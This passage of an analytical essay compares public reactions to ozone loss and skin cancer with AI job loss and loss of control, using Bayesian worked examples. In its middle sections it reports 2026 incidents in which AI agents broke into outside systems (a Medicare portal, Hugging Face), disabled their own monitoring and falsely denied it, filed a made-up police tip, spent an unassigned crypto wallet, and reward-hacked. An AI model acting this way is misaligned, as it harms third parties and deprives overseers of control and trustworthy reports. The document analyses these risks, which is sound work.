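The other usual explanations are cheap substitutes, favourable cost estimates, scientific agreement and the ozone hole. Most of them explain why governments acted, but only some help explain why people believed the ozone layer was thinning.

DuPont identified a replacement for its best-selling CFC in 1976 and patented a way to manufacture it in 1980, long before the treaty. According to Pielke, the head of its Freon division later spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Having a replacement mattered most for policy, because regulators could ban a gas without taking away anyone's refrigerator. It probably mattered for belief as well. In the 1970s a DuPont executive had told senators that the ozone theory was purely speculative. By 1986, with substitutes well advanced, the company was calling for an international freeze on emissions. When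 the largest producer argues for limits, people have one less reason to doubt the danger, whether or not they fear skin cancer.

Sunstein's own explanation is that Americans acted in their own interest both when they accepted the Montreal Protocol and when they refused the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. EPA figures from the time put the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its cost at $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, Americans would have gained a net $1,352 billion. Leading analyses of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that it would cost the United States a great deal and bring it little benefit.

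Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, answered a newspaper article in which Sunstein made a similar case. Grundmann argued that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials pushed the treaty through against resistance from the White House, American manufacturers wanted their European rivals to face the same rules, and substitutes then became available quickly. Grundmann relies on the history by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Yet Benedick himself called the economists' study "a major break", and the papers that the National Security Archive has since published support him. They also support Grundmann's account of how hard much of the cabinet fought the treaty. Most likely, the coalition got the treaty passed, and the study gave it an argument that people like Hodel could not easily answer. Daniel Magraw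 (2008) objected separately that a far wider range of activities causes climate change, so any comparison of the two treaties makes the ozone treaty look better than it should.

Sunstein's explanation conflicts less with the one based on skin cancer than it first appears to. The benefits were so large mainly because the EPA expected ozone loss to cause millions of deaths from skin cancer. The disease therefore influenced the decision through a calculation, which could convince even an official who had never worried about getting skin cancer. But the calculation assumed the chemistry was right, so it could show that ozone loss would be expensive, not that it was likely.

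Scientific agreement did bear directly on how likely ozone loss was, but its timing doesn't match the public's reaction. The National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory in 1976 and added that waiting two years to regulate would do little harm. In 1982 it suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977. Agreement grew stronger with a large international assessment in 1986 and a NASA panel in 1988. This can help explain the treaty and the stricter limits that followed, but the public had reacted most strongly in 1975, when scientists were least sure.

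The remaining explanation is the ozone hole. A 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This was the first strong evidence from the atmosphere that manufactured gases could destroy ozone, a question on which skin cancer had no bearing. If belief in ozone loss rose in the late 1980s, the hole is a better explanation than skin cancer, which had been just as frightening ten years earlier. The hole clearly affected negotiators, but judging by that fourteenth place, it affected the public less than is often claimed.

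### Fair skin in Europe

Europe's response to the ozone warning is evidence against the idea that fear of skin cancer made ozone loss credible. Skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly endangers light-skinned people, and Europe had many of them, so the warning should have worked there too. But according to Sunstein, who draws on histories of the negotiations, the 1975 fall in CFC use was entirely American, and the public in most European countries remained fairly indifferent. European leaders accused the United States of "scare-mongering" as late as 1985.

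Britain resisted limits on CFCs most stubbornly. Its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, and exports of the gases earned the country a good deal of foreign currency. Other countries with fair-skinned populations supported cuts. Sweden began to phase out CFC sprays in 1979, Canada arranged a voluntary reduction, and Norway and Finland later joined the United States in asking for strict limits.

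The comparison is rough. Britons get less sun than Texans, so their risk was different, and indifference is again a matter of attention more than belief. Still, the same disease and the same chemistry led to a boycott in the United States but indifference in Britain, so a shared mechanism cannot have been enough by itself. American campaigners and newspapers had drawn the connection loudly and often, which suggests that people had to hear about it before it could influence them.

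### When people blamed the ozone hole for global warming

The most revealing evidence on the premise comes from a mistake. Many people believe that the ozone hole causes global warming, and they picture it like this:

pollution → a hole in the ozone layer → more sunlight gets in → a hotter planet

The extra ultraviolet that gets in does not work that way. Ozone loss by itself cools the planet slightly, according to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists. Most warming comes from carbon dioxide, which keeps heat from getting out. The two problems do have a cause in common, because CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone:

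less ozone ← CFCs → some global warming

Ozone-destroying gases trap more heat than many people assume. Hakai Magazine reports an estimate by Michael Sigmond and colleagues that these gases caused 30% of the rise in global temperature between 1955 and 2005. The gases caused both ozone loss and this part of the warming, but they caused the warming directly, by trapping heat, and would have done so even if they had destroyed no ozone.

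The best figures on the mistake come from Spain. In a national survey in 2000, 59% of people thought the statement "Climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer" was completely or probably true. By 2013, in home interviews with 1,300 adults, the share had risen to 71.1%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Pablo Meira Cartea, who worked on the later surveys, writes that comparative research has found the belief in every society studied, and among people with very different amounts of scientific education. The campaigner David Fenton (2024) puts the share in the United States at 40% but names no survey, so his figure deserves much less weight.

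The Spanish numbers also warrant caution, because interviewers read the idea out and asked whether it was true. Agreeing with a plausible sentence is easier than coming up with it, so probably far fewer than seven in ten Spaniards would have mentioned ozone if simply asked what causes climate change. Some of the increase may also be because different organisations ran the first and last surveys.

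The belief has lasted. In 2005, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's *Ozone depletion and global warming* already called it one of the most common mistakes in discussions of the atmosphere. Steven Brechin compared several countries in 2010 and concluded that it was fading, but Meira Cartea replied that it was not fading in Spain. In 2023, NOAA's *Heat Trapping Blanket Reframe Card* advised people who explain the climate to compare carbon dioxide to a thickening blanket, partly to stop listeners from thinking of the ozone hole.

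Meira Cartea's explanation is that people learned about ozone loss first. In the 1970s and 1980s, they learned that pollution was damaging the ozone layer and letting in dangerous sunlight. When they heard in the 1990s that pollution was also heating the planet, they reused this picture instead of forming a new one, and kept its link to cancer. Much of the Spanish public regards cancer as the main health threat from climate change, although the two are connected only through ozone.

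Skin cancer, a harm people felt, became linked in some minds to global warming, a catastrophe with a different mechanism. The argument about AI might seem to rule out such a link, but the people who made it thought the mechanism was the same. They believed that one hole let in both the rays that caused tumours and the warmth that melted ice, and their being wrong about the atmosphere made no difference to how the idea spread. The mechanism that matters for belief is therefore the one people think is at work. This weakens the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because fear of one harm may attach itself to another with an entirely different cause if people confuse the two.

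It is much less clear whether linking warming to the ozone hole made anyone more likely to believe in it. According to Meira Cartea, people had already heard about climate change and used the hole to make sense of it, so belief in warming may have come first. Testing this would require comparing people who hold the mistaken view with otherwise similar people who do not, which the national percentages don't allow. The indirect evidence suggests a small effect. Meira Cartea describes the mistaken view as apparently of minor importance in whether people respond to climate change. Ungar judged in 2000 that the climate was still in "a public limbo", the same year that 59% of Spaniards attributed climate change to the ozone hole, although Ungar wrote mainly about North America, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. But if the fear of skin cancer had carried over to global warming at close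 to full strength, warming should also have become a hot crisis, and it became one only briefly, because of a drought.

The mistake of blaming global warming on the ozone hole points people toward the wrong remedies. A person who thinks the hole is heating the planet has a reason to give up hairspray but little reason to drive less, since exhaust fumes don't seem likely to make holes. In the early 1970s, giving up hairspray would have helped the climate a little, because the CFCs in spray cans also trap heat. But by 2000, nearly all American spray cans had been free of CFCs for two decades. Anyone who blames the hole and then hears that it is healing could also reasonably conclude that global warming will soon be over.

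## How job loss and loss of control come about

The people who blamed global warming on the ozone hole were wrong about the mechanism. The third premise of the argument about AI is that job loss and loss of control come about in different ways, whatever the public believes. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote that loss of control is not an extension of job displacement because it "involves an AI acting against its overseers". A reader's comment carries no authority, but we can check the point by writing out the chain of causes behind each outcome.

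### From a cheap chatbot to a layoff

Job displacement goes like this:

AI does a task well enough and cheaply enough → an employer chooses to use it → the employer needs fewer people → someone loses work

Suppose a company pays forty people to answer customers' emails, and a chatbot can now answer most of them for a small fraction of the cost. The chatbot doesn't have to be as good as the staff, because the company may accept slightly worse answers to save on salaries. The staff keep their jobs until a manager decides to use the chatbot. Even then, the company might spend the savings on offering help at night and in more languages, and keep most of the staff for difficult cases. If it has no use for them, it lets them go. A manager can also misjudge the chatbot and dismiss people whose work it can't do, and then the company will probably have to hire again.

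People make the decisions all along this chain, and the person who loses the job knows about it the same day.

### From an unintended aim to loss of control

Loss of control, in its active form, goes like this:

training gives an AI system an aim that nobody intended → the system has enough ability and access to act on it → people fail to notice or stop it → loss of control

An aim here is any result a system's behaviour works toward, whether or not the system wants anything. Unintended aims arise because developers don't write aims directly into a modern AI system. They have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the system so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score, training reinforces it. This is called *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game,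 in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

The system was harmless because all it could do was steer the boat. An unintended aim becomes dangerous when a system can write software, use the internet or spend money.

AI can cause layoffs while doing exactly what its owner wants, whereas loss of control requires AI that does something its owner does not want. If the chatbot answers every email perfectly and stops as soon as a manager tells it to, the forty people will probably lose their jobs sooner. Any conflict over the chatbot is between people, the staff and the company, and the company can end it by switching the chatbot off and hiring the staff back.

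Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture. The contrast doesn't apply to it because it could result from many decisions much like this company's.

### Each harm with and without the other

If the mechanisms really differ, it should be possible to describe each harm happening without the other.

| | People keep control of the AI | People lose control of the AI |
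|---|---|---|
| **People lose jobs** | An insurer replaces 400 claims handlers with AI that settles claims just as its managers want. They can switch it off at any time. | An electricity company replaces its control-room staff with AI. The system starts blocking orders to shut it down, and nobody is left who can run the grid by hand. |
| **Nobody loses a job** | A radiologist has AI check each scan for anything she missed. She can ignore it or turn it off. | A laboratory trains a research model that it never sells. The model copies itself to computers in many countries, and nobody manages to remove it. |

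The insurer's AI is a disaster for 400 households, but a researcher who worries only about loss of control would find nothing wrong with it. Nobody has lost work to the laboratory's model, and no employer has heard of it.

The table shows only that the combinations are possible, and some may be much more likely than others. The two harms could often occur together because both depend on how capable AI is. At the electricity company, job loss also makes loss of control worse, because the operators who could have taken over from the AI are gone. That is a reason to worry about both harms at once, but dismissing the operators didn't cause the system to block the shutdown orders.

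### Job loss under the three tests

The dose test is whether more of what causes layoffs would bring loss of control. More of it would mean cheaper, more capable AI used by more employers. At the extreme, obedient AI would do all paid work. That would be an enormous upheaval, but people could still turn the systems off. Greater ability would make any unintended aim more dangerous, so job loss partly passes the test. But loss of control also requires the unintended aim, whereas enough ultraviolet light is catastrophic by itself.

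The removal test also gives a mixed result. Banning all capable AI would prevent both harms, but narrower remedies could prevent one without the other. A law that made employers keep human staff would protect the forty people at the email desk but leave the laboratory's research model running. A training method that made AI follow its developers' intentions perfectly would prevent active loss of control, but it would save no jobs and would probably eliminate some, because a bank that doesn't yet trust AI with customers' money would have less reason to keep its clerks. Phasing out CFCs prevented both the ozone catastrophe and the extra skin cancers, whereas a remedy for loss of control could make job loss worse.

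On the evidence test, a layoff can confirm that AI does the work well enough and that an employer is willing to rely on it. It doesn't show whether training produces unintended aims or whether people could stop a system that had one, which are the parts of the chain that sceptics doubt most. If anything, an employer who keeps the AI after a year has found that it mostly follows instructions.

So the third premise is right about active loss of control. Its mechanism has almost nothing in common with that of job loss except the AI's ability.

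### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

Some other harms that have already happened are much closer to loss of control. An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, for example by searching the web and running programs. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had done things nobody asked for, on real computers belonging to other people. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

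One took place in Australia. OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

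OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. Staff there first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister was angry about the delay.

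The most serious published case ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In May, OpenAI was training new research models cut off from the internet and, in many cases, from one another. The agents found ways to get online and leave each other messages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant, and testing resumed. Agents being tested on hacking then broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected the unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs. It linked them to the break-in the next day and later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

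This case has nearly every step in the chain leading to loss of control. OpenAI found that its models had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during training, and that the training had reinforced this. Forlini quotes a similar explanation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that when the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway". The agents also had the ability and access to act, and for weeks people overlooked what the agents were doing. But OpenAI was able to stop them once it understood what was happening. The case therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

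In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls the year's cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. That is a fair description of the unintended aims and human inattention involved. After these incidents, it is hard to argue that AI systems cheat only in games and staged experiments, or that people would surely notice if one broke out. It is still unclear whether people could stop a much more capable system, and an agent that OpenAI shut down is weak evidence that they couldn't.

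The agent cases also do better than job loss on the other two tests. The same behaviour in more capable systems with more access would make loss of control more likely, without any new kind of cause. Closer monitoring and training that stopped rewarding such behaviour should reduce both the small incidents and the risk of losing control.

How common this behaviour is depends a lot on the circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity, which found four cases of models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems and no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested one of the company's models with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards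 off. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The two figures aren't comparable as rates, because most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, and a model can't break into outside systems it can't reach.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases and grades them by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. It warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse cases.

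### Too persistent, or hostile?

One objection to reading these cases as small versions of loss of control is that the agents were trying too hard at their assigned jobs, which may cause trouble but isn't the same as plotting against the people they work for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) attributes most of the behaviour it describes to what it calls persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

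Much of the evidence supports this reading. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many had found the answer days earlier but kept going because they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the answer alone would not earn the score. They were wrong about the scoring, so the extra hacking gained them nothing. In the four incidents from Anthropic's search, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company in those conditions may simply be following instructions.

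Persistence explains other cases less well. In July Anthropic had one of its smaller models make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. The company had forbidden it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not mentioned forms. The model had met no obstacle, so persistence hardly explains why it made up a sighting.

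In October OpenAI reported two agents that weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. One had been told not to send messages during an earlier search, and treated this as a reason to silence security alerts. The other removed its monitor while moving a program, to match the code it was copying from, and then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial could mean that the agent was hiding something or that it had lost track of its own changes. Language models often describe their own work wrongly.

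There were also signs at Hugging Face that agents were drifting from their assigned tasks. Some began gathering passwords and access for the whole group. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents coordinating toward "goals nobody had specified". This goes beyond a single agent persisting with its task when blocked, but falls short of what Anthropic calls *agentic misalignment*, where a model pursues a motive of its own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

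Most of the published cases are probably over-persistence, and the objection is right that they give little evidence of hostility. But loss of control doesn't require hostility. A system that works around every obstacle to finish its task could come to treat the off switch as another obstacle. Whether the problem is persistence or hostility matters more for the remedy. If it is persistence, developers can reward agents for admitting that a task is impossible and check whether this helps. A system with hostile aims might behave well whenever it was watched, which would make it far harder to correct.

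### Chatbots and young users

Some people have already suffered a far more personal harm from AI than a breach of a statistics portal. People talk to *companion chatbots* as friends or partners, and some teenagers use general-purpose chatbots in the same way. The best-known case is Adam Raine, an American sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that web searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until such deaths were in the news that month. They point out that any parent can imagine losing a child, which makes this a felt harm even for families who have not experienced it.

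A chatbot that harms a lonely teenager may be a small case of misalignment, depending on what its developer intended.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to keep users in conversation as long as possible. The chatbot flatters a boy and discourages him from logging off to see his friends. Like the AI that replaced the claims handlers, it is doing what its owner wants at somebody else's expense. The boy may want it too. A system can do what both its developer and its user intend and still be bad for the user, as cigarettes are.

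Now suppose the company sincerely wants the chatbot to support people in distress, but trains it partly on which answers users like. People tend to like agreement, so the chatbot learns to agree, even with a girl who says nobody would miss her. This is reward hacking, like the boat that circled for targets. Something close to this happened on a large scale in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been part of the cause.

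A chatbot might also lack the ability to recognise that someone is in danger. A more capable system would miss the danger less often, so the dose test gives the opposite result here.

The three causes are hard to tell apart from outside, and a real case may involve all of them. When the cause is unwanted agreement, harm to young users and loss of control share one step, in which training produces an aim that nobody intended. The later steps toward loss of control are missing. The chatbot can access only the conversation, and the company can change it or shut it down. A grieving family has reason to believe that an AI product can behave in ways its makers never wanted, but has learned nothing about whether people could stop a system that resisted them.

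### The harms people feel and the harms that match

The agent cases are closer in mechanism to loss of control than chatbots or layoffs are, but hardly anyone has felt their effects. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until the company told them almost three months later. They then found their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed statistics from a government website without permission. This alarms officials, and Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027, but the case is unlikely to frighten most people.

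Anybody with a job can imagine losing it, so one would expect warnings about job loss to move people. The results agree with this in a test of campaign messages that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 1,063 people. The themes of jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. However, the researchers favour campaigns built on everyday harms, measured willingness to act more than belief, and ran the test before the incidents of 2026.

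This mismatch exists partly because companies sell AI that mostly does what customers want. That is the AI people encounter, and its reliability is one reason it threatens their jobs. Many of the worst agent cases involved unreleased models or tests with safeguards switched off, so the public never encountered them. The mismatch could shrink as more people let agents handle their email and money. In June, one of OpenAI's models got stuck on a task during testing, found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them. If an assistant on somebody's phone did that with the family savings, the harm would be as easy to picture as a tumour, and it would come from an AI system doing what its owner did not want.

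## What job loss tells us about the chance of loss of control

A farmer who already suspects that rats spread plague should worry more about plague when he finds gnawed sacks in his barn, because the sacks are a sign of rats, though they don't show whether rats spread plague. Critics can use the same reasoning to reply to the argument about AI. If very capable AI makes both mass layoffs and loss of control more likely, then mass layoffs are a reason to think that AI is very capable, and therefore that loss of control is more likely than it had seemed.

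According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that when two events occur together more often than chance would explain, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The critics reason in the opposite direction, from a shared cause to events that occur together, which works only if the cause makes each event more likely. Very capable AI clearly makes layoffs more likely, but people disagree about how much it adds to the chance of losing control.

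### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Evidence supports an idea if it is more likely to turn up when the idea is true than when it is false, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the support. A wet street is good evidence of rain, but not if a cleaning lorry sprays the street every morning.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. P(J | C) means the probability of J if C is true.

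- C: AI becomes very capable within some period, say ten years. P(C) = 0.3.
- J: there is mass job loss, and employers say AI is the reason. P(J | C) = 0.8 and P(J | not C) = 0.2.
- L: people lose control of AI. P(L | C) = 0.1 and P(L | not C) = 0.005.

The example also assumes that J and L are independent once we know whether C is true. Among futures with very capable AI, loss of control is then equally common with and without mass job loss, and the same holds among futures without such AI. Out of 10,000 imaginary futures, we get:

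| | Very capable AI | No very capable AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Mass job loss | 2,400 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| Mass job loss and loss of control | 240 | 7 | 247 |
| No mass job loss | 600 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| No mass job loss, but loss of control | 60 | 28 | 88 |

People lose control in 335 of the 10,000 futures, so belief in L starts at 3.4%. If mass job loss comes, only the 3,800 futures that include it are still possible. AI is very capable in 2,400 of those 3,800, which raises belief in C from 30% to 63%. People lose control in 247 of the 3,800, which raises belief in L to 6.5%. If mass job loss does not come, belief in L falls to 88 out of 6,200, or 1.4%.

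So the critics have a point. Job loss nearly doubles the chance of loss of control in this example, although neither harm causes the other. One formula gives the size of the rise:

P(L | J) − P(L) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(J | C) − P(J | not C)] × [P(L | C) − P(L | not C)] ÷ P(J)

In this example, the estimated chance of loss of control rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.095 ÷ 0.38, or about three percentage points. It doesn't rise if someone is already certain whether AI is very capable, if layoffs are equally likely whether or not AI is very capable, or if very capable AI is no harder to control than other AI.

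### Why job loss cannot raise belief above 10%

Job losses can at most convince someone that AI is very capable. If AI is very capable, the chance of losing control in this example is 10%, so no number of job losses can raise belief in L above 10%. Job losses give no information about whether training produces aims that nobody intended.

Direct evidence of misalignment changes P(L | C), which was 10%. Suppose that news of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers persuades someone to double it to 20%. Their belief in L rises to 6.4% without any job loss, almost as far as mass job loss raised it before. If mass job loss follows, their belief rises to 12.8%. Job loss therefore raises belief in L more among people who already worry about misalignment.

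Mass job loss would raise a sceptic's estimate much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with unusually good records, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is not the same as loss of control, but the figures suggest how widely informed people can disagree. Someone could start at 0.12% in the example by setting P(L | C) at 0.4% and P(L | not C) at zero. Mass job loss would then raise their belief in L to 0.25%, so they would still be a sceptic.

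One could also question the assumption that J and L are independent. Employers replace staff with AI that follows instructions, so widespread replacement might be a sign that AI is well behaved. Suppose that, of the 300 futures in which very capable AI escapes control, only 180 have mass job loss, because employers in the others trusted AI too little to depend on it. If the total number of futures with mass job loss stays the same, seeing mass job loss raises belief in L only to 4.9%. Mass job loss could instead make loss of control more likely if replacing staff gave AI access to systems it could misuse.

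A widely discussed event can be weak evidence about the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, drew on interviews with 21 AI experts and three top forecasters to collect 75 questions about future events whose answers would affect how worried people should be about AI. Eight top forecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answers to such questions. The interview questions due for an answer in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting websites. With only eight forecasters, the exact ratio means little, but the result is a reason not to treat job loss as strong evidence just because it is widely discussed.

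### Layoffs wrongly blamed on AI

The example assumed that mass job loss blamed on AI would be fairly rare without very capable AI. That may be wrong, because employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. For example, a company that hired too many people can tell investors that AI has made it more efficient instead of admitting the mistake. This is called *AI washing*.

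*The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) describes a dispute over job cuts at the Australian airline Qantas. The airline announced that it would cut 850 jobs and move some office work overseas as part of an overhaul built around AI. A union representing its staff accused it of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". If the union is right, people in another country will do much of the work for less money, and the cuts are evidence more about wages than about AI.

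If AI washing is so common that P(J | not C) is 0.6 instead of 0.2, mass job loss occurs in 4,200 of the 7,000 futures without very capable AI, and seeing it raises belief in L only from 3.4% to 4.0%. The layoffs look the same to the public, but they have lost most of their value as evidence.

American figures for 2026 fit this picture but do not prove it. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item on data from the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Yet the firm's total for all causes fell by 41% to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Government, which had announced far more cuts the year before, accounted for more than half of that fall, but cuts elsewhere also fell by over a fifth. We would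 expect cuts blamed on AI to rise within a shrinking total if employers were relabelling ordinary layoffs, but also if AI was replacing people while other reasons for layoffs became less common. In August, The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) called the evidence "patchy", which still seems right.

The November figures are harder to dismiss. Employers attributed 28% of that month's job cuts to AI, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that the cuts now included insurers and makers of consumer products. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. It doesn't sell AI, so it has less reason than a technology company to exaggerate what AI can do. But the plan shows what its managers expect of AI, and they can be wrong.

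IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) names Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank among the companies that have reversed job cuts attributed to AI and taken staff back. On the day a layoff is announced, nobody outside the company can tell whether AI made it possible or a manager made a mistake. Better evidence that AI can do the work would be that a year later the work is still getting done and nobody has been rehired. Announced cuts can also understate AI's effect on jobs, since an employer that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce.

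### When the predicted layoffs do not come

By Bayes' rule, if mass job loss would be evidence for loss of control, its absence must be evidence against it. In the original example, belief in L has a 38% chance of rising to 6.5% and a 62% chance of falling to 1.4%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, equals the starting belief, so nobody can reasonably expect news about jobs to raise their belief on average. A campaigner who tells people to treat mass layoffs as a sign that AI is becoming dangerous also gives them a reason to worry less if the layoffs never come.

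So far, the United States has not had mass unemployment. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). This disproves predictions of mass unemployment in 2026, but not predictions of it by 2035.

A failed prediction also damages trust in whoever made it. Suppose an AI researcher told a translator in 2024 that she would be out of work within two years. Two years later, she is still working, and the same researcher warns her that people could lose control of AI. She has good reason to give this warning less weight than if the researcher had never mentioned her job. The worked example doesn't include this loss of trust, which would occur even if job loss and loss of control had no common cause, because she is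 judging the forecaster as well as AI.

The translator could also relax too much if mass job loss doesn't happen. The researcher may have been right about what AI could do but wrong about what employers and customers would do with it. Very capable AI still arrives in 600 of the 6,200 futures without mass job loss, and people lose control of it in 60 of those 600.

### Measuring AI's ability directly

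In the example, job loss is evidence for loss of control only because it is a sign of how capable AI is. Someone who can observe AI's capability directly should therefore learn little from job loss. Philosophers say that the common cause, AI's capability, *screens off* one effect from the other. Once we know for certain that AI is very capable, the chance of loss of control is 10% whether or not anyone loses a job. Someone who is already 90% sure that AI is very capable gives loss of control a 9.1% chance at first, and mass job loss raises that only to 9.7%.

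Tests on paid work measure AI's ability fairly directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Three people then compared each result with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures would be obvious to any client, such as an eight-second video delivered instead of an eight-minute one.

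Less than a year later, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that improvement came from new test conditions, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for the company's new model, compared with 17.9% for the previous version.

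A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could take over 41.3% of jobs. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or managing a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. When their colleague at the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its real work, none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

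Because of these gaps, job loss is still some evidence even for people who follow the tests. Ability is a matter of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause with many possible values should screen off its effects from one another only once we know its value. The index measures AI's ability only roughly, so if companies replaced their project managers with AI and did not need them back, even the people who made the index would learn something. But the objection is mostly right. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold while American employers announced fewer job cuts than the year before, so anyone judging AI by layoffs alone would have missed most of that progress.

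Most people have never heard of the index, and layoffs are much easier to notice. People can also try AI themselves, but a quick trial can mislead. In one of the architecture projects, an AI used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the client needed was crude and misshapen. An employer that depends on the work will eventually find such faults, so a job that stays gone is a useful sign of AI's ability for people who cannot check it themselves. However, this sign tends to come late, and people have to work out whether the employer is giving the real reason for the job loss.

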